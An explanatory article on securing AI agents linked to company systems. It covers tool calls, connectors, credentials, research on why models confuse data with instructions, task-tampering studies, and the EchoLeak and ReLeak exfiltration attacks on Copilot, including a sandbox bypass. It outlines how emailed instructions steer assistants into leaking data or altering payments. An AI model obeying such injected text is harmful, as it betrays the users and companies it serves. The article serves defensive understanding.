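# Security of AI agents connected to sensitive company systems

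## How AI agents are connected to company systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions in other software. A chatbot can explain how to deal with a supplier's invoice, but an agent with access to the accounts system can find the invoice, draft a reply to the supplier and prepare the transfer. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, databases, code repositories and payment systems. This creates a security problem because the agent has access to these systems while strangers write part of the text that steers it.

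Agent deployment is still patchy. The consultancy McKinsey ran an online survey from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Each figure covers a single business function, so the share of respondents scaling agents in any function must be at least 12% and is probably much higher. Many organisations seem unprepared to secure the agents they plan to deploy. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that the network-equipment maker Cisco found most organisations planned to deploy agents, while 29% considered themselves prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution.

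### From a request to an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the host application, carries out any actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement.

1. The host assembles one sequence of text. It contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool that the model may use, and the clerk's request.
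2. The model returns a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example "read message" and the number of the message.
3. The host runs the matching piece of code. That code contacts the mail service and presents a credential, which the model has no need to see.
4. The host adds the result, here the text of the email and its invoice, to the sequence and sends all of it back to the model.
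5. The model returns a further tool call or a final answer. For as long as it returns tool calls, the host goes round again.

By the second round, the sequence contains text from the company, the clerk and whoever sent the invoice. The model processes this text together, and its next tool call depends on all of it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places instructions in that text to try to get the model to follow them.

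Outside text can reach an agent through retrieval and memory as well as tool results. In retrieval, search software picks passages from the company's documents and adds them to the sequence. Many agents use it, and many also keep a memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions that the host adds to later ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-authored by agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that data from tools and memory greatly enlarges the area open to attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent with memory can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone. For example, if an email leads the invoice assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed banks, the note remains after the email is gone.

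A company can intervene between steps 2 and 3, because a tool call is only text until the host runs the code. The host can refuse the call, log it or hold it for a person to review. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls conform to the declared format, but a request to pay the wrong account can still have a valid format. OpenAI also advises developers not to let the model fill in values that the software already has. This advice is meant to make tools work better, but it does more for security than strict mode does. If the software supplies the order number for a refund, the model can still request a refund at the wrong moment, but it cannot select a different order.

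A company can inspect each of an agent's actions beforehand only if its own code executes the tools. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the company's application receives the response.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that links an agent to a data source or service. Developers used to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a common standard to solve this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since spread widely. When announcing the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of deployments, since automated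 build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three kinds of MCP software: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server connects to a data source or service and offers tools for using it, such as "search messages" or "create draft". It can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. Anthropic tells developers that when a user adds an MCP server to its assistant Claude, the server appears as a connector.

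A tool call travels over the network as a short message containing the tool's name and arguments. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required the sender to put the tool's name in the message header as well, which network equipment reads first. A gateway between the agent and the server can therefore block a specific tool without reading the rest of the message. The header does not include the arguments, so the gateway must still read the full message to enforce rules about who may receive a payment or how much. The protocol project also redesigned how a server can interrupt a call to ask the user for a missing value or a confirmation. The database company Supabase wants to use this feature before a query deletes data.

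The design gives each server only the information it needs, keeps the full conversation with the host, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. This helps prevent a server from collecting data it doesn't need. It protects much less against misleading text, because the host combines the results from all servers into the sequence that the model reads. A sentence in an email can therefore influence the model's next call to the payment server, even if the mailbox server and the payment server never exchange a message.

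Other protections depend on the people who write and install the software. Anthropic requires every tool to declare whether it can change data, but the connector's developer makes that declaration, so it can be wrong if the developer is careless or malicious. More generally, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the protocol alone cannot guarantee the security of such controls, which depends on disciplined implementation.

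### Credentials

A mail service or payment system carries out a request when it comes with a valid credential, such as a password, a secret key or an access token. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission. Agents generally get their access in one of two ways.

An agent with a service account has its own identity. One example is Microsoft's Payables Agent, which processes invoices in the accounting software Business Central. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent has a unique user identity, administrators assign its permissions, and the system attributes every action to that identity. This makes it clear in the records which actions the agent took. However, anyone who can give the agent instructions can indirectly use its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an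 agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to also clean up the firewall logs, it deletes them.

With delegated access, the agent uses the access of a particular person, who signs in to the service and approves the connection. The service then issues a token to the agent's software. Anthropic says that users sign in to each of its connectors individually, and that the permissions match what the user can already do on the outside service. A finance director's agent can therefore open the payroll even if the director only wanted help with one supplier, while a junior clerk's agent cannot. Least privilege, the rule that each component should have only the access its present task needs, applies to both arrangements, but neither enforces it automatically.

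Credentials are also a target for attackers. The agencies warn about keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect badly. MCP lengthens the chain of authorisation, which can cross several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The July version of the protocol tightened security in part of this chain by tying a client's credentials to the server that issued them, so the client cannot reuse them elsewhere.

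A valid credential identifies the account making a request, but not the reason for it. The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice assistant, in which a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts and the audit logs look legitimate, because the trusted account did perform each action.

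### The invoice assistant

A company might set up an AI assistant for its accounts department to read the department's mailbox, look up suppliers, draft replies and prepare payments. In a cautious setup, a clerk sends each reply and releases each payment. The company will feel some pressure to skip the clerk for routine replies and small payments.

| Tool | What it reads or changes | Credential | Who can write the text involved |
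|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages and attachments in the accounts mailbox | Access token for that mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Look up supplier | Names, bank details, past invoices | Service account with read access to the accounts system | Accounts staff, often copying from suppliers' documents |
| Draft reply | The mailbox's drafts folder | The mailbox token, with permission to save drafts | The assistant, often quoting the sender |
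| Prepare payment | The queue of unreleased payments | Service account that cannot release payments | Accounts staff and the assistant |
| Keep notes | The assistant's memory | The host's own storage account | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read |

The company writes the system prompt, and the clerk writes the request. Outsiders can influence everything else in the last column, directly or indirectly. Supplier records look like internal data, but many of their entries originally came from documents written outside the company.

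Companies can already buy something close to this set-up. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product that monitors a mailbox, extracts the text of PDF invoices, matches each invoice to a vendor and drafts a purchase invoice for review. Because the product processes any email that reaches the mailbox, Microsoft recommends using an internal mailbox whose address vendors don't know, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud. The first row of the table would then cover only staff who forward mail, rather than anyone with the address, but the PDFs they forward would still contain text written by outsiders.

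Security specialists sort possible harm by which of three aims it undermines. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. The assistant would breach it by quoting one supplier's prices in a letter to another. Integrity means that nobody alters data or transactions without authority. The most obvious and expensive breach here is a changed account number on a payment. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The Microsoft product handles at most 100 emails a day, so a flood of junk in an exposed mailbox could delay real invoices.

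### What it means to rely on an agent

An organisation relies on an agent when it lets the agent's output take effect without an independent check. Reliance in this sense depends on procedure, so an organisation may rely on an agent that nobody there trusts much.

A check can catch a fraudulent invoice only if it is independent of that invoice. If a clerk finds that the account number on a prepared payment matches the one on the invoice, the match doesn't show that the account belongs to the vendor, because a fraudster may have written the invoice. Telephoning a number that the company already had on file would be an independent check. The Microsoft product allows for such a check. When the agent creates a new vendor record, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, and Microsoft notes that companies usually telephone the vendor's finance department before they approve a bank account.

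A company can also rely on some of an agent's outputs and not others. The company with the invoice assistant may check every payment but still rely on the assistant to find every invoice in the mailbox, because no one looks for the ones it missed. Reliance can also grow when settings change, even if the model stays the same. Microsoft promises that its agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, but it lets users skip the step in which they verify incoming email, and it intends to make some other review steps optional over time.

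The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This appears to exclude the invoice assistant, which handles bank details whether or not a clerk approves the payments. Companies that still want to use an agent for such work need to answer three questions.

Whether someone can misdirect the agent depends on who can write to its inputs and how the model responds to hostile text. Evidence has to come from tests, which are useful only if their results are reported. Microsoft states that it tested its agent with malicious invoice content, but it gives no success rates.

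An agent's tools and credentials determine what it can do, so a company can work out the agent's possible actions without predicting how the model will behave. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between model failures, which are hard to predict, and conventional controls on tools and the environment, which can limit the damage. For example, if an invoice assistant cannot release payments, a misleading email cannot cause it to release a fraudulent one.

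The third question is whether the system itself is sound. The previous two assume that the model, the host and the connectors are what the company believes them to be. A connector with a hidden flaw can leak the mailbox even when the model works as intended, and the Forum warns that an agent may inherit weaknesses from its tools that its developer does not know about.

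## Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in a model's input to get the model to follow them. The attack is direct when the attacker enters the instructions personally, for example by typing them into a company's public chatbot. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model processes for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruitment system to do this, and someone who emails instructions to the invoice assistant doesn't need access to the company's systems either.

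The software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022. At the time, people mostly worried about users typing hostile text into simple applications. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could leave the text where an application would later retrieve it.

Several other problems resemble prompt injection. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's safety rules, and the person doing it is usually the model's own user. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the resulting action may not break any safety rule, since the invoice assistant is meant to prepare payments. In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, so the flaw is in the model itself, regardless of what users later give it to read. Ordinary fraud relies on a false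 statement that a human clerk might also believe, such as a bill for goods that nobody ordered.

### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Willison's name for the attack alludes to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send queries to a database. Suppose that the accounts software looks up a supplier's account number by pasting the supplier's name into a query:

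```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien Ltd'
```

The apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the name too early, and the database treats the rest as SQL. Here this only causes an error, but an attacker who controls the name could write valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it.

A parameterised query prevents this by leaving a gap for the name:

```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
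```

1. The program sends the query with the gap still in it. The database works out the structure of the command: one table, one column to return, one comparison.
2. The program sends the name separately, as a value.
3. The database compares that value with the names in the table. The apostrophe is now an ordinary character, and a "name" full of SQL commands matches no supplier.

With a parameterised query, the database determines which command to run before it receives the untrusted text, so the text can't change the command. This stops SQL injection only where programmers use it, and in March 2024 the US agencies CISA and the FBI still described SQL injection as prevalent. Parameterised queries also don't check whether data is accurate, so if a fraudster supplies a false account number, the database will still store it.

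A company might give a model a similar task, prompting it to find the supplier named in an email and prepare the payment. The host adds the email, and the model computes its next tool call from the whole sequence of text, without fixing the structure of the task before the email arrives. A developer can put the email between tags, which looks like the gap in a parameterised query, but the tags are part of the same sequence, and their effect depends on how the model was trained. The developer also can't stop the email from affecting the tool call altogether, because the supplier's name and the amount have to come from it.

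### The argument that models are inherently confusable

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix.

1. A model processes a prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.
2. Nothing in this process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.
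3. Developers can try to detect attacks, train the model to put instructions first, or mark the data. All of these lay a boundary over a technology that has none.
4. Developers can therefore reduce the risk, but they may never remove it as parameterised queries remove SQL injection.

David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix a program like this, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model.

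The claim about a single sequence is accurate for standard models. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the word "pay" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in a stranger's email. In the next stage, called attention, the model calculates how much each token should draw on each of the others. The score for tokens *i* and *j* is

```
score = (h_i · h_j) / √d
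```

where h_i and h_j are the current vectors of the two tokens and d is the length of a vector. No term in the formula represents where either token came from.

A model that only predicts the next token can still learn that emails and system prompts play different roles. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that a simple classifier can reliably separate instructions from data using the internal state of ordinary models after several layers of processing. But the models infer this difference from context, and an attacker can write some of that context.

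Hosts wrap text in tags that mark it as coming from the user, a tool or another source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these tags determine the way a model internally represents the text's source. The researchers put identical passages inside each kind of tag and trained classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. They then took text that sounded like a user's and tagged it as a tool result. In three models, the classifiers gave this text a 79% to 88% chance of coming from the user. That chance would have been close to zero if the tags alone determined how the models represented the source.

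The same team ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. They succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal state showed the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time when it showed the most. This is a correlation, but an experiment with chat models suggests that writing style is a cause. When the researchers had hostile passages reworded to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. So standard models do separate instructions from data to some extent, but outsiders can affect that separation by changing how they write.

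### Could training or a new design create a real boundary?

Training a model to ignore instructions in its data lowers the risk without changing how the model works. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used full knowledge of the models' internals to attack two such defences, and succeeded up to 70% of the time. Newer training resists attacks better. In *SecPO* (2026), two attacks that also used the model's internals succeeded 5.8% and 10.6% of the time against a small model.

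Other researchers have tried to build the source of each token into the model, which challenges the NCSC argument more directly. In the method of Zverev and colleagues, the application labels each token as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For a data token, the software takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "pay" then has one vector in the system prompt and another in an email, and the sender of the email can't choose which one the model receives.

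The team then trained the models on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks. Scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points on a test of whether models obey a command in their instructions but ignore the same command in their data. In one benchmark of text tasks, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time instead of 14.7%. In a tougher set, StruQ-OOD, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%.

In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer onward with the rotation. Yet the StruQ-OOD attacks still succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary version. The model contained the information about the source but often failed to act on it. All these tests involved a single request and reply, whereas an agent reads and acts many times in a row.

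Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, make the label act on attention itself. Their application assigns each token to one of four sources: the company, the model's own output, the user, or external content. The model adds a learned number, b, to the attention score, and its value depends on the sources of the two tokens:

```
score = (h_i · h_j) / √d + b(source_i, source_j)
```

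Training makes b strongly negative wherever the model's own output would draw on external content. The researchers report that attacks almost never succeeded on four datasets, and that the design also withstood attackers who knew the model's weights and tailored their attacks to the design. If others confirm this, it will be the best evidence so far that a model can itself keep data separate from instructions.

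There are two reasons for caution. First, attention exponentiates scores to get weights, so adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^b relative to the others. A value of −5 would cut that relative weight to less than 1% of its former size, but no finite value would cut it to zero. Second, and more important for the invoice assistant, the design's formal requirement that the model remain useful covers text from the company, the model and the user, but not external text such as invoices. The assistant is useless unless it can draw on the invoices it receives.

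Claims like this also need repeated testing by people with full access to the model. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes another way to mark data with a signal outside the text. An attacker with the model's weights broke the original version. Further training against such attacks did not fully stop the attacker, who still got the model to follow an instruction on one or two of 50 test items.

Some researchers think that standard models can never offer a guarantee. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, begin with the problem of telling trusted from untrusted text by its internal vectors alone. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

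```
½ × (1 − TV)
```

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of vector never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. With a TV of 0.98, even an ideal classifier would be wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker could keep searching for texts that fall within that 1%.

Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap to some degree at the model's input, because a word has the same vector wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the deeper layers, and this assumption is the weakest point of the proof. Their theorem does not cover designs that enforce separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model or by leaving decisions about tools to outside software.

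David C writes both that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that it can't be. The evidence supports the weaker claim, "may never". Today's standard models have no boundary between data and instructions that an attacker cannot influence, and the designs that might provide one have not yet been tested in agents doing real work.

### People are deceived by text too

A sceptic might reply that this standard is too strict. Companies employed clerks to process invoices long before language models existed, even though criminals sent false ones. If a model makes no more mistakes than a clerk, it is unclear why a company should demand a mathematical guarantee from it.

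An AI assistant can mistake an approval quoted in an email for approval from its own user. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure for up to 15 rounds. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases, and the revised ones in 96.7%. In many of the successful attacks, the assistant had mistaken a quoted approval for its user's.

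The researchers then sent the best emails, unchanged, to models from other companies. The emails worked on OpenAI's gpt-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Google's gemini-3-pro in 92.6%. An attacker can practice on a copy of the model, which a fraudster can't do with a human clerk. The attacker can then use the emails that work against every company that runs that model, and perhaps against some that run another.

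Human clerks can be deceived too, so companies have them follow procedures, such as calling a supplier before changing its account number. The comparison with humans is therefore a reason to put similar procedures around a model rather than trust it to manage without them.

### When the bank details really have changed

Suppose an invoice contains the line "our bank details have changed", followed by a new account number. The line gives no instruction. It may well be true, because suppliers do change banks, and a company that ignores it may send money to a closed account. It may also come from a fraudster. The wording can be identical either way, so even a skilled reader can't tell which it is from the invoice alone.

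Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this kind of case into a general argument. If an honest situation and a fraudulent one look exactly the same to the agent, it acts on the claim with the same probability p in both. It therefore helps the fraudster with probability p and fails the honest supplier with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to 1, so making the model more suspicious lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount.

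Evidence from another source can distinguish the honest situation from the fraudulent one. For example, the company can telephone the supplier on a number it already had. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable situations will always exist, since this depends on what the agent can verify. Bank details are easy to verify. Checking a remark in an email that the department head has approved a refund may take more work, and an agent that disregards every such remark will also disregard the genuine approvals.

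Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could make mistakes. It could treat the new account number strictly as data and still put it on the payment. It could also ignore an instruction it should follow because the instruction came from an outsider. If a supplier writes "please quote reference 4471 with your payment", the assistant should normally do so.

Filters that search for instructions have the same difficulty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed prior authorisation, and in the other the sender made a neutral request. They ran two of Meta's prompt injection filters on the emails and measured how often each filter rated an email claiming authorisation as more suspicious than a neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. Neither version contained the crude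 commands that these filters look for, so the test shows a gap in what they cover but provides little evidence of how well they detect those commands.

### Attacks that alter the task itself

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a study from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose defining an attack by authority rather than wording. By their definition, outside content is a prompt injection when it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A false claim about something the source has authority over is only misinformation.

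In one example, a buyer on a marketplace wants a refund for a damaged item. The user tells the agent to take the amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the dispute evidence, the buyer writes that the refund should be $1,074.99. That figure is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for the refund, a false story about the damage would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

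The researchers call this kind of attack task tampering. The agent still does its assigned job with the expected tools, but gets a value or a conclusion wrong. To measure it, they built 90 test cases in three simulated settings: an office assistant dealing with vendors and clients, a software project that takes contributions from strangers, and the marketplace. Each case has a fixed task, attacker and harmful outcome. The researchers varied what the planted text misrepresents and wrote 1,343 attacks that each use one approach and 90 that combine several. They ran every attack on five models, with no defence and with each of seven defences.

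The table gives the results for the single-approach attacks. Each percentage is the share of attacked runs that ended in the harmful outcome, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the results for a defence that looks for injected text and removes it before the agent reads it.

| What the text misrepresents | What the buyer writes in the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
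|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule to apply | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The recorded sum leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
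| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The detector handles attacks on the goal well, and these most resemble the commands used in earlier tests. In the two models examined more closely, it completely removed 78% to 85% of these attacks, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a record, which read like ordinary business information. The difference remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect. Restricting the agent's tools according to the task reduced the success rate across all attacks only slightly, from 17.0% with no defence to 15.4%. The harmful action was usually one that the task required, but with the wrong amount or recipient.

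In one case, a buyer wants a refund for a $2,799.99 camera and submits measurements showing that it takes 8 pictures a second instead of the 20 stated in the listing. Under the platform's policy, the decision depends on whether there is measurable evidence of a defect. In the seller's evidence, the attacker describes the buyer's measurements as subjective impressions. If the agent accepts this description, it applies the right policy to misclassified evidence and wrongly refuses the refund.

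These percentages could overstate or understate the risk to a company. None of the five models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 in 20.6% of runs and on its successor, Sonnet 4.5, in 11.1%. But the researchers didn't tune their attacks to beat each model, as a determined fraudster might. They also made the agent's job easier than it would often be in a company, because every request specified which record or procedure settled the disputed question. The two models studied more closely cited that source in about 99% of the cases where they openly resisted an attack.

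A company can help the invoice assistant in the same way by deciding in advance which source is authoritative for each value. The invoice shows what the supplier is asking for, the purchase order shows what the company agreed to pay, and the verified supplier record shows where the money should go. Under these rules, if a message says the supplier's bank details have changed, someone must telephone the supplier before the account number on the payment can be changed.

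## How an injected instruction becomes a breach

A model that obeys an attacker's email can do harm only if the software around it provides the means. Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice assistant, telling it to collect every supplier's bank details and send them to an outside address. The model can do this only if it has a tool that reads the supplier records and some way to get the details to the fraudster. Without them, the clerk sees a strange answer at worst.

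Two short checklists help a company find dangerous combinations of access. Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, published one in June 2025, and Meta published the other that October.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
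- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

Outward channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as one, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link to click. When a browser loads an image, it sends its web address to the server that hosts the image. If the model has added a supplier's account number to that address, whoever runs the server can read the number in its log.

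Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule from Chromium, the browser project. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

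Changing state means altering something in a system, for example by deleting a file or adding a payment to a queue. A new session begins when the model restarts without the text it has read so far. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email instructing the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this in three ways: let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

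An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. Meta suggests that the agent could browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, provided the software disables its outside communication at that point. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the model's context.

The two checklists look similar but cover different harms:

| What the misled agent does | Does this take the full trifecta? | Does this take A, B and C? |
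|---|---|---|
| Forwards private emails to an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a fraudulent payment to the company's queue | No, because no data has to leave | Yes |
| Submits false information through public web forms | No | No, because it needs no private access |
| Tells a clerk that a genuine invoice is a duplicate | No | No, because the agent changes nothing itself |

The fraudulent payment shows the main advantage of Meta's rule, which covers state changes as well as data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed the addition. He later updated the post to object that an agent which reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Meta's original diagram had marked that combination as safe. One of Meta's examples, a research assistant that fills in forms and sends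 requests to any web address, fits this description.

Meta doesn't claim that an agent is secure once it satisfies the rule. The rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, and Meta notes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. A wrong answer from the invoice assistant could still do harm, since a clerk who believes that an invoice is a duplicate won't pay the supplier.

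The invoice assistant has all three of Meta's properties. Strangers can write to its mailbox, it can look up private supplier records, and it can add payments to a queue. Restricting it to trusted senders would help only partly, because a criminal may have broken into a real supplier's mailbox and the company's supplier records also contain text that outsiders wrote. Under Meta's rule, the assistant therefore needs supervision, which the clerk provides by sending each reply and releasing each payment.

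With the clerk in place, the assistant could still leak data, because email isn't the only way out. In the case known as EchoLeak, data could leave through software that displayed the assistant's answers.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. People outside the company can't use Copilot, but they can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

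Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to exploit this in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is CVE-2025-32711, and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The team's own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), describes the attack in detail. In outline:

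1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. Any sender's address will do.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject that the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the information leaves the company.

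Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but only if they were written in certain formats.

The browser was a further obstacle because it would load images only from approved sites, which included Microsoft Teams. One Teams service would fetch content from any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites, but unlike the Teams route, it required the victim to accept an invitation.

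The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not automatically reach the whole mailbox, so the damage depended partly on what the employee had asked Copilot about.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the malicious email. An attacker could make that more likely by covering many common office topics in one long email. The attacker could also instruct Copilot not to cite the email, which would leave the employee with little reason to suspect anything.

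According to Ravia, no setting that a customer's administrators could change would have prevented the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) emphasises that the attacker needed no account or access, only a single email.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which content from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is a version of the confused deputy problem. Ravia argues that the new term will help developers build specific defences, though his company sells such defences. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, thought the attack was an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

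### ReLeak

The network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the researchers continued to study Copilot. On 3 December 2026, they announced three more zero-click attacks on it. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents these attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts.

All three attacks began with an email to an employee. When Copilot processed the email as part of a normal request, it could follow the instructions inside to retrieve and leak emails, documents, financial information and other data that the employee had permission to see. The employee didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. Microsoft's protections against injected prompts didn't stop the attacks.

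The attacks differed in how the data left:

| Attack | What carried the data out | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft Teams, while fetching an image | By June 2025 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Bing, while fetching an image | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background software, while processing a file | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot's own environment for running code | 17 September 2026 |

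The Bing attack closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and Bing passed that information to the attacker's server when it fetched the image.

In the file attack, Copilot created a document and put the stolen information in a web address inside it. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to the company's online storage, where Microsoft's software later followed the link. This could happen after the conversation had ended, so closing Copilot would not have stopped the leak.

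The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to write programs and run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server, without needing a trusted service such as Teams or Bing to relay it.

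The researchers showed that each attack worked on its own. They did not demonstrate all three together.

Microsoft has fixed all three flaws but has said little publicly about two of them. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on the attacks, only the sandbox flaw had a public CVE record, with a severity score of 8.6. The other two had reserved CVE numbers but no published details. Customers therefore had little official information to judge whether Microsoft had repaired an underlying weakness or only blocked one route of attack.

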